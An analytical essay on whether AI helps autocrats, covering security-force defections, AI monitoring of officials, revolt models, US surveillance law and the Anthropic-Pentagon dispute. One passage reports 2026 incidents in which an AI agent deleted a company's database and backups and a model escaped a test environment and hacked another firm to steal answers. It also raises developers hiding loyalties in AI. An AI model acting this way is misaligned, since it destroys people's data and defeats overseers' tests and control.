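*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Security forces had defected in about half of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. Soldiers often change sides because they see the government losing, so some of these defections were a result of the campaign's success rather than a cause. The rest of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections, through strikes, boycotts or splits among politicians.

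Which forces defect is fairly predictable. Eva Bellin (2012) compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 and found that armies with their own career paths, rules and reputation, as in Tunisia and Egypt, let the ruler fall. Armies whose officers shared a family or sect with the ruler, as in Syria and Bahrain, fought for him. Autocrats know this, so many fill their guard units with relatives, members of a minority or foreigners. Armed drones would therefore change the least for rulers who already have such units, and the most for a ruler like Krenz, who had to rely on men from the same city as the marchers.

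### Watching subordinates

A ruler may need soldiers to shoot at a crowd only once or twice in his life, but he has to worry about his ministers and generals every day. That worry creates a trade-off between loyalty and competence, which Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A clever minister can better judge when a plot against the ruler would succeed, so a ruler who fears plots may prefer a less clever one. Stalin had three of his five marshals killed or left to die in prison, along with thousands of lesser officers, and in the winter of 1939 the Red Army fought disastrously against Finland.

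Gunitsky and Schneier argue in *The AI Autocrat* (2026) that AI lets autocrats escape the trade-off either by watching their subordinates more closely or by doing without them.

China has already tried using AI to monitor officials on a large scale. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases to find officials whose spending, property or family connections did not fit their jobs. Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although the government had restricted it to 30 counties and cities. Officials resisted it, and in 2019 local governments began to roll it back. Gunitsky thinks it was probably too good at catching corruption for the people who had to run it.

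The rollback is weaker evidence against monitoring than it looks, because local governments controlled Zero Trust and so could drop it. A system run from Beijing would be harder to drop. China has gone back to the idea since Xi Jinping asked in January 2025 for new tools against corruption. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes how software flagged several tenders handled by Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang province. Investigators found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the committees that reviewed their bids. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) records several other cases from the same system.

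Catching bribe-takers is also different from catching plotters. Bribes leave traces in bank records and tender prices, while two generals can agree on a coup in a private conversation that leaves no record. Corruption can hold a regime together, since officials who profit from it have a reason to defend the regime. A ruler who punished all of it would make enemies of people he needs. He would probably do better to keep the evidence and use it only against officials who disappoint him. Software that compiles a file on every official makes such blackmail much easier.

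Monitoring also threatens a check on elected leaders. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants help democracies survive because politicians cannot see everything they do or think. An official who considers an order illegal can delay it, leak it or quietly fail to carry it out. AI can merge records from separate systems, which lets a leader find and punish such officials in large numbers. Because the same searches would also expose officials who steal, a government can introduce them as an anticorruption measure and later use them for other purposes.

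### Replacing them

Rulers who replace staff with AI have fewer subordinates who could plot against them or protest publicly. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, has since said that some of RT's anchors are generated by AI and that the police will never search their homes.

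Russia's minister for digital development told a forum in Moscow in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would bring autonomous AI agents into 50 percent of government sectors, services and operations within two years (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). That is a much looser target than having agents do half of the government's work, and the announcement also promises that "people come first". Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that the Chinese Communist Party regards its present security system as too dependent on human effort and wants AI to do the work through drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots.

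So far these are mostly intentions, and the easiest jobs to automate are the ones done entirely with words and pictures. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) uses "the last mile" to mean the step from knowing about an opponent to stopping him. Rulers still rely on people for this step, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Cheap surveillance may increase a ruler's need for them, because software that finds ten times as many offenders creates ten times as many decisions about whom to visit, and an officer who could once ignore a warning nobody else knew about now ignores one that is on record. Lian expects the burdens on autocrats to grow in ways they did not foresee.

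### A smaller and stranger palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection to the autocrat's plan is that engineers have to build, repair and retrain AI systems, and a ruler usually can't judge their work. He would therefore replace thousands of unreliable officials with a much smaller group that he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected the emperors and eventually auctioned off the throne.

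Engineers who run a ruler's AI systems would have power over what the ruler sees. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted calls and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay an alert for a few hours or let a recognition system fail on the day the challenger acted, and it would look like a technical fault.

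Russia already treats such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine, the government exempted their companies from taxes, subsidized their mortgages and let them defer conscription. It then excused them from the mobilization of September 2022. According to Gunitsky, it had to offer these benefits to so many of them because an AI system may need only a few engineers, but the government cannot know in advance which ones.

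The founder of China's Ming dynasty, the Hongwu Emperor, abolished the office of chancellor in 1380 after accusing the chancellor of treason. He then had to do the work himself, and during eight days in 1384 he received 1,660 documents. His successors handed the reading to secretaries and palace eunuchs, some of whom became more powerful than most ministers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on the history of imperial China to argue that rulers could lose authority to AI in the same way, without any rebellion. If software prepares every decision, failures become less visible even when they are no less common, and real authority gradually shifts to whoever or whatever prepares the decisions.

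Most autocracies also cannot build leading AI systems and will have to rent them, so others could cut off their access. The UAE's largest AI project, for example, is a giant data center in Abu Dhabi that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate. The US government has shown that it can cut off such services. In June 2026 an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company, which could not tell foreigners from Americans, switched them off for everyone until the end of the month. Suppliers can also refuse particular uses. Goodwin and Salem (2026) recount in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the department responded by labeling the company a supply-chain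 risk. Carnegie Endowment researchers worry that this leverage also gives a handful of companies power over elected governments.

Rulers have long hired foreign guards, though, because such men have no local following. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavians, and in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid half a billion dollars to a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater, to raise a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign engineers may appeal to rulers for the same reason.

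The objection has other weak points. A ruler could easily afford to keep a small group happy. Paying a thousand engineers a million dollars each per year would cost $1 billion, about half a percent of what China spends annually on public security. A ruler can also split the work among rival teams, as dictators have long done with their secret services. And engineers who disable a ruler's surveillance still need somebody to depose him, unless they also control his weapons.

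Even if Gunitsky and Schneier are right about the danger, it threatens the ruler, not necessarily the autocracy. Svolik found that insiders removed most of the dictators who fell, and engineers would be a new kind of insider. A coup by them could put another autocrat in charge of the same machinery. The people who marched in Leipzig had a chance because the men facing them came from their own city, and some had relatives in the crowd. Protesters have no such ties to forty technicians in a distant data center or to a contractor in another country.

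### If the systems maintained themselves

Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. How long the digital praetorians last depends on how soon AI can do their jobs. Software maintenance is among the things AI does best, so it will probably replace some of these engineers before it replaces all of them. Their hold on the ruler would not shrink in proportion to their number, since the last few would know things that nobody else did.

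Machines would take longer to replace the people who keep the hardware running. Data centers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips. A regime whose software maintained itself but ran on imported chips would still depend on foreign suppliers, who could weaken its AI systems over several years by withholding chips, even if they could not shut them down immediately.

If a regime closed that gap too, no person would be left who could refuse an order. The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals and on who had set them. Davidson and colleagues fear that developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in the system before the ruler received it. The AI might also carry out orders in ways he did not intend. Raghavan and Schneier describe two incidents from 2026. In April, an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. In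 July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to steal the answers. Neither system was rebelling, but a ruler whose police force behaved this way would have reason to want human officials back, since they might call him before acting, as Hackenberg called Krenz.

Full automation would end the danger of mutiny but leave the ruler with a single point of failure. It would be worse for the public than any arrangement that relied on engineers, because the system would include no people who could change their minds.

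### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Rulers have needed ordinary people for more than enforcement. In "Is Democracy a Fad?" (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that states where most adults can vote have existed for only a small part of the history of states. He suspected that something about the industrial economy had made them possible, and that automation could take that away.

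Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the research on what that something was. He found three main explanations for why elites gave up power:

- **Equality.** Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, and capital became easier to move to another country, so elites had less to fear from voters who wanted to tax them.
- **War.** Before automated weapons, states won wars with large numbers of willing soldiers. Leaders found them easier to recruit when they also extended political rights, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and citizens who paid higher taxes for them demanded the vote in return.
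- **Skills.** Industrial employers needed educated workers, so it became worthwhile to spend public money on schools, and educated workers could bargain for more.

Von Knebel thinks AI could weaken all three. It may widen inequality, which would give elites more to lose from majority rule, and it reduces the need for soldiers and skilled workers. The need to tax citizens for wars may still restrain governments from starting them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. They argue that a government that gets its revenue from AI would have little reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them, because it would not need what they produce.

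The historical part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. Stalin and Hitler raised two of the largest armies ever without giving their soldiers a say in government. Rulers can force the people they need to work or fight, so being needed gives people power only if they can refuse without being punished.

The argument about armies has already been roughly tested. Missiles and precision weapons made mass armies less useful from about the 1970s. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and France ended it around the turn of the century. Between those dates, the number of democracies rose faster than ever before. Mass armies may have helped create democracies, but democracies did not need them to survive the next several decades. The democratic decline since 2009 could be a delayed effect of the move away from mass armies, though nobody has shown this.

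Pensioners also don't fit the idea that rulers look after people only when they need them. They neither fight nor work, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote in large numbers. People can keep using the vote after the reason they got it has disappeared. But the vote protects pensioners because officials, courts and soldiers accept election results. If machines controlled by one person replaced them all, the vote would protect pensioners much less.

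Von Knebel himself doubts one popular explanation, that elites gave way because they feared revolt. He notes that countries with many armed citizens are no more likely to be democracies, and that Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. However, gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since the crowds in Leipzig had no guns. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) used a better measure, revolutionary events in neighboring countries, and found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after such events. This is what one would expect if elites feared revolt. The British prime minister Earl Grey expressed this fear in the early 1830s, when he said his electoral reform aimed to prevent the need for revolution.

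### When a revolt pays

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned this explanation into a model in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A country has a rich elite, which receives a share θ (theta) of total income, and a larger group of citizens, who receive the remaining 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt and win, they take everything, but the fighting destroys a share μ (mu) of output, leaving them with 1 − μ. They therefore gain from a revolt when θ is greater than μ, meaning that the elite takes more than the revolution would destroy.

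An elite that faces this threat can repress the citizens or give them something. To make a revolt pointless, it has to leave them at least as well off as they would be afterwards, so it must hand over at least θ − μ. Money alone often fails, because citizens expect the payments to stop once the crowds go home. That is why, in the model, elites sometimes grant the vote, a promise that is harder to take back. Suppose repression costs the elite a share κ (kappa) of its own income. It will prefer repression if κθ is less than θ − μ, or if κ is less than 1 − μ/θ. (The book's own condition is more complicated, because voters in a democracy may tax the elite more than this minimum.)

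The table shows five cases for an economy that produces 100 units. Repression costs the elite 40 percent of its income in every case except the second, where it costs 5 percent.

| Case | Elite's share (θ) | Destroyed by revolt (μ) | Citizens now, and after a revolt | Smallest concession | Cost of repression | Elite's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 45 | 30 | 55, then 70 | 15 | 18 | Share power |
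| AI only makes repression cheaper | 45 | 30 | 55, then 70 | 15 | 2 | Repress |
| AI only raises the elite's share | 80 | 30 | 20, then 70 | 50 | 32 | Repress |
| AI raises the elite's share and makes revolt costlier | 80 | 60 | 20, then 40 | 20 | 32 | Share power |
| AI makes revolt ruinous | 80 | 85 | 20, then 15 | 0 | 0 | Ignore the citizens |

If AI does the work that people now do and a small group owns it, θ rises. Citizens have far more to gain from a revolt in the third case than in the first. For the same reason, the elite has far more to lose by satisfying them, so it represses them. In the fourth case, a revolt would destroy so much that citizens would settle for less, which makes it worthwhile for the elite to concede.

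Nobody knows which way AI would push μ. An economy that runs on a few data centers could be easy to wreck, and if its systems obeyed only their owners, rebels might capture the data centers but be unable to use them. That would put μ close to 100 percent. But much of the economic damage from past revolutions came from people not working, and automated factories could keep running while people were in the streets. If the machines would work for whoever won, μ would fall, and citizens would have more reason to revolt.

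The cost of repression, κ, matters most in the end. As κ approaches zero, the elite represses whenever θ is greater than μ. In the fourth case, cutting the cost from 40 percent to 5 would make repression cost 4 units instead of 32, and the elite would stop sharing power. An MIT economist interviewed in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) said that separating surveillance from expensive police forces could make autocracies look less violent, because they would stop unrest before it began. But cheap surveillance lowers only part of κ, since the rest is the cost of Lian's last mile.

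The model leaves out a lot. It treats the elite as one actor, although splits within the elite brought down the Soviet coup of 1991, and it assumes that citizens who revolt can win. In a later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are about equally strong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply that idea to artificial general intelligence. They warn that governments that automate their officials' decisions could become despotic, but also that private groups with powerful AI could become so capable that the state loses its authority. In the second case, citizens would have no working government to elect.

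### What oil states suggest

Oil gives rulers an income that does not depend on most of their people, so oil states are the closest precedent for rulers who could rely on AI instead. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this. They followed countries over time, using records back to 1800, and found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not make a country more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government itself collects the money. A privately owned AI industry would then be less dangerous than one the ruler owned, unless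 the ruler later took it over.

Gulf monarchies also show that rulers may pay people they do not need. After the uprisings of early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion in new spending on jobs, wages and housing. In the model's terms, he handed over part of θ − μ and kept the political power. Von Knebel thinks future elites might do the same, and that such regimes could be the most stable autocracies because their people would be fairly content. The migrants who do most of the work in several Gulf states are far worse off politically than the citizens, although the economy could not run without them. Employers can replace them and governments can deport them, so being needed does not give them bargaining power.

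Institutions that exist before the money arrives make a large difference. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one, and Drago and Laine cite it as a country that escaped the resource curse. That protection can weaken over time, since Venezuela was a democracy with oil for forty years before Hugo Chávez began to dismantle its institutions. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely.

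Even with oil wealth, the Shah of Iran depended on his workers. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and he fled in January 1979. Like the engineers Gunitsky and Schneier discuss, the oil workers were a small part of the labor force whose work was essential. An AI economy could give a similar group the same power if it still needed them.

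A government with oil money still has to pay human police and soldiers, whereas AI could replace some of them. Oil also replaces a country's tax revenue but not its workers' skills, which AI could replace too. Both differences suggest that citizens would be worse off in a fully automated economy than in an oil economy. However, oil deposits stay in one place, while copies of an AI model can spread to people the government does not control.

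### Labor's share of income

If AI were already making workers unnecessary, their share of income should be falling. In the United States, employee pay and benefits fell from about 58 percent of gross domestic income in 1970 to about 52 percent in the early 2020s.

That decline happened before AI could have caused much of it. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very large companies. The share fell by a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would take well over a century to reach 30 percent. If AI lowered it by two points a year, it would take eleven years. One low year would not be enough to tell these rates apart, but several years of declines of a point or more would be the first real sign that the economy had begun to resemble an oil state's.

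The figure is also a poor measure of θ. Much of the half that does not go to employees goes to pension funds, homeowners, small businesses and the self-employed, so the elite's share is well below 50 percent. A fall in the workers' share also does not by itself make them powerless. Dockworkers earn a tiny part of national income but can stop a country's trade in a day. They would be weaker if employers could run the port without them, but the national accounts will show that only after it has happened.

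## Whether democracies can keep AI from being turned on their own citizens

In a democracy, an official who objects to an order can often refuse it on legal grounds, for example by insisting on a warrant or asking where the legislature authorized the program. This works only if the law covers what he was ordered to do. The United States has some of the world's oldest limits on government searches, but they leave out much of what AI makes practical.

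### What American law leaves open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches a person's private affairs. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that this protection does not cover some records that people share with a company, so police did not need a warrant to get a suspect's bank records or a list of the numbers he had dialed. These rulings mattered less when companies knew little about their customers.

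The Court has since narrowed the rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, concerned a bank robber whom police identified by asking Google which phones had been nearby. The Court held that getting only a few hours of location data from a company is also a search (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority that people should not be seen as sharing private information with companies, which could then freely pass it on to the government, "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

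In both cases the police had demanded the data, but an agency can also buy it. Brokers compile personal profiles from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, and sell them. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT describe the government's purchases in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026). In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years, and that its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. Another supplier, X-Mode, paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app and dating apps, and sold the location data it collected to the military.

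The main federal law on stored data, from 1986, limits what the government can demand from phone and internet companies but does not apply to data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called *Carpenter* a narrow decision that does not address purchases, and intelligence officials have suggested that a company can consent to selling data about its customers. *Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that *Carpenter* is narrow, but it did not involve a sale, so whether a company can give that consent is still unsettled.

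| What an agency wants | Where it gets it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| One suspect's movements for a week | His phone company | A warrant |
| A list of phones near a crime scene | Google | Normally a warrant, since *Chatrie* |
| The movements of millions of phones | A data broker | No warrant, in the government's view; the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Public social media posts | The internet | Generally no warrant |
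| Conversations on the street | Microphones | Unsettled |

Brokers often sell location data without names, but that protects people very little. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 percent of them. A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office probably has only one possible owner. An analyst could have identified the owners of a few phones this way, but AI can do it for all of them and add each owner's posts, purchases and browsing.

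In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei raises the same problem about speech. He thinks the government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to them all before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens.

He may be too pessimistic about the courts. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to bug a public phone booth. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the Baltimore police, who had used planes to photograph most of the city and trace people's movements. Any passerby can see someone walk down a street, but the judges held that reconstructing everyone's movements over weeks was a search. The same reasoning could apply to recording a whole city's conversations. However, the ruling came months after the planes had stopped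 flying.

Courts are even slower when a program is secret, because people who cannot show that the government watched them usually cannot sue. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that covered records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government had secretly decided that nearly all call records were relevant. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, and in 2015 a court ruled against it and Congress ended it. That was a real success for the American system, but it depended on a leak.

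### Red lines, and reasons to cross them

Amodei wants democracies to rule out using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he calls "entirely illegitimate". He considers autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI harder cases, because democracies may need them for defense. His general rule is that a democracy should use AI to defend itself in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic rivals.

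American law does little to prevent the propaganda he fears. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorized. In 2005 its auditors found that the Department of Education had broken this rule by paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote President George W. Bush's school reforms under a contract worth about $240,000. If an AI conversation costs five cents, the same money would pay for 4.8 million of them, so limiting spending would hardly restrain a government that used AI.

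Besides the right to AI as capable as the government's, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that Congress stop agencies from buying data for bulk analysis and ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work. Autonomous weapons used abroad would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior officers. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight. He also wants AI companies to have more internal checks than other private firms.

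The ban on buying data from brokers would be the easiest to write. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The ban would still leave the government free to analyze its own records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another, with the stated aim of reducing waste and fraud. Combined tax, benefit and immigration records would reveal a great deal about most residents, even if the government bought no data.

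Congress has not used its other opportunities to tighten the rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including those they exchange with Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) reported in August that the law had expired more than two months earlier, and urged Congress to close the law's loopholes before renewing it. The surveillance powers were to stay in place for a year despite the lapse, according to Baratta's *Pulte or Not, the Surveillance State Won’t Stop* (2026).

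Governments also have good reasons to want these tools. London's Metropolitan Police scans faces in public and compares them with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, the force made 962 arrests this way, more than a quarter of them for offenses involving violence against women and girls. Terrorist plots can leave small clues in travel records, purchases and messages, and a rule that requires suspicion of a particular person would keep analysts from searching for those clues before they know whom to suspect. To find networks of fake accounts run by a foreign government, analysts must also examine large numbers of public posts, many by ordinary citizens. A ban on all bulk analysis would stop this work too.

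These examples involve two tasks. Looking for a known person is fairly easy to limit, because a judge can approve the list and police can delete every face that does not match. Screening everyone for signs of danger faces the calibration dilemma, because people planning attacks are probably even rarer than people organizing against a government. A system that flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would still flag about 26,000 American adults. Second checks could shorten that list, but the government would still have to read everybody's data first. A law that allowed the first task and restricted the second would preserve most of what the police can show to be useful.

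### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract can forbid uses of AI that the law allows, but only if both sides agree to it. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", so autonomous weapons had replaced propaganda in Amodei's original pair of red lines. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what happened next. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

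The two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about surveillance itself. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also quotes Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, who argued that the president and the department, not a tech company, should control military operations. The ACLU and CDT reply that a promise to obey the law does not rule out mass surveillance, because much of it is lawful or becomes so when government lawyers secretly interpret the law. In their brief, they also cite a press report that Anthropic had not objected to Claude analyzing data collected under foreign intelligence law, which can include Americans' messages. Anthropic's own red line may therefore allow more surveillance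 than it seems to.

Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. OpenAI soon agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

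Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March 2026 and ruled against the government in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, but found the broader measures "illegal and baseless", according to Law&Crime. She considered the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing it.

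The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. In their final ruling on September 25, the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

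On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the split leaves Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported in April that defense contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

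The cases concern whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing to help it use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. Neither court decided whether the government may do such watching. If the September ruling stands, other companies will have a strong financial reason not to insist on similar limits. Blanche also has a point, since voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a less scrupulous company could use the same power to set worse terms. But his argument would be more persuasive if Congress had already written the limits into law.

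### What police and immigration agencies have done

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. The court also criticized the force for not properly checking whether the software was biased. Police forces wrote more detailed policies, and their use of the technology then grew rapidly. In January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to fifty.

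By the police's own count, London's system scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The court's ruling made the police more careful, but senior officers still largely decide who goes on the lists, under rules that police forces write. Parliament has not passed a law specifically about live facial recognition, so a future government could direct the same vans at a protest by changing the list. Britain's protection against political use depends heavily on police restraint and on courts that can act afterwards.

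American police more often use facial recognition to search for a suspect after a crime. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States who have publicly reported wrongful arrests after police relied on false matches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches because software had matched his driver's license photo with a blurry image of someone else. He was held for about 30 hours. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. The settlement set one of the country's strictest police policies on facial recognition, but it applies only to Detroit and took Williams four years to get.

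Immigration agencies have gone further. US Customs and Border Protection uses software to analyze drivers' travel patterns and flag "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. Officers also use a phone app to scan people's faces and check them against government databases. In 2025 the news site 404 Media published an internal Department of Homeland Security document stating that people could not refuse a scan and that the department would keep the photos, including those of citizens, for 15 years. A 2023 department directive had given citizens a right to decline some scans and barred officials from acting on a match alone. The directive, which the department could abandon without a vote in Congress, disappeared from its website in early 2025.

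The State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of sympathy with terrorists. In a trial over the arrests of students who had protested the war in Gaza, an immigration official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website run by a pro-Israel group, and written reports on more than a hundred people. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting such protesters violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts can restrain this kind of surveillance when it leads to an arrest that can be challenged, but they have much more trouble protecting people who delete their posts or stay away from protests out of fear. The names in this case came mostly from activists, and AI would let the government compile a far longer list without their help.

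Within the European Union, Hungary went furthest in using facial recognition against peaceful protest. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban the annual Pride march in Budapest and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. The EU's AI Act, which had just begun to apply, restricts live facial recognition by police to purposes such as finding serious criminals and missing people, but the EU did not stop the Hungarian law. More than 100,000 people marched that June, probably more than at any earlier Pride in the city, and the police announced that they would not fine the marchers. Prosecutors later charged the city's mayor, who had helped organize the march. The size of the crowd protected the marchers better than EU law did, and the cameras could achieve little without a government willing to punish so many people.

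### Backsliding without AI

V-Dem attributes the decline of American democracy in 2025 mainly to a less assertive Congress, and its explanation does not involve AI. Even without AI, a legislature can stop checking a president, and earlier cases of backsliding, such as Hungary's after 2010, happened before governments had language models.

Some of the first officials dismissed in 2025 held oversight posts that Congress had created. In January Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. He also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had investigated the phone records program, and left it with too few members to issue reports. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office. The timing matters for AI because civil servants who might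 resist an unlawful order now have fewer places to report it.

AI could make existing democratic backsliding harder to reverse, even if AI did not start it. In 2025, U.S. agencies gained more data and better software at about the same time as they lost supervisors. A later Congress could restore the supervisors, but it would also have to persuade a president to give up the software and the combined databases.

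### Who sells surveillance to weaker democracies

Countries with weaker courts and legislatures usually buy surveillance systems from abroad. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, studied this trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They collected records of 1,636 AI export deals and of which companies sell facial recognition to which countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals and American companies made 128.

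Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition from China. They showed no such preference for American AI, or for China's other advanced technologies. They also bought more Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, much as Chinese police bought more after local protests. Weak democracies that bought it during unrest later had less fair, less peaceful and less credible elections.

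This is some of the best evidence that exported AI helps elected governments become more autocratic, but it does not establish cause. A government that plans to rig an election has reason to buy cameras first, so the purchases may only reflect its intentions. Unrest can also cause both purchases and repression. The trade data also doesn't show how many of the systems worked. Zambia illustrates the problem. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of the Chinese technology company Huawei had helped Zambian security officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. Huawei denied it. Two years later the opposition won the presidential election by almost a million votes.

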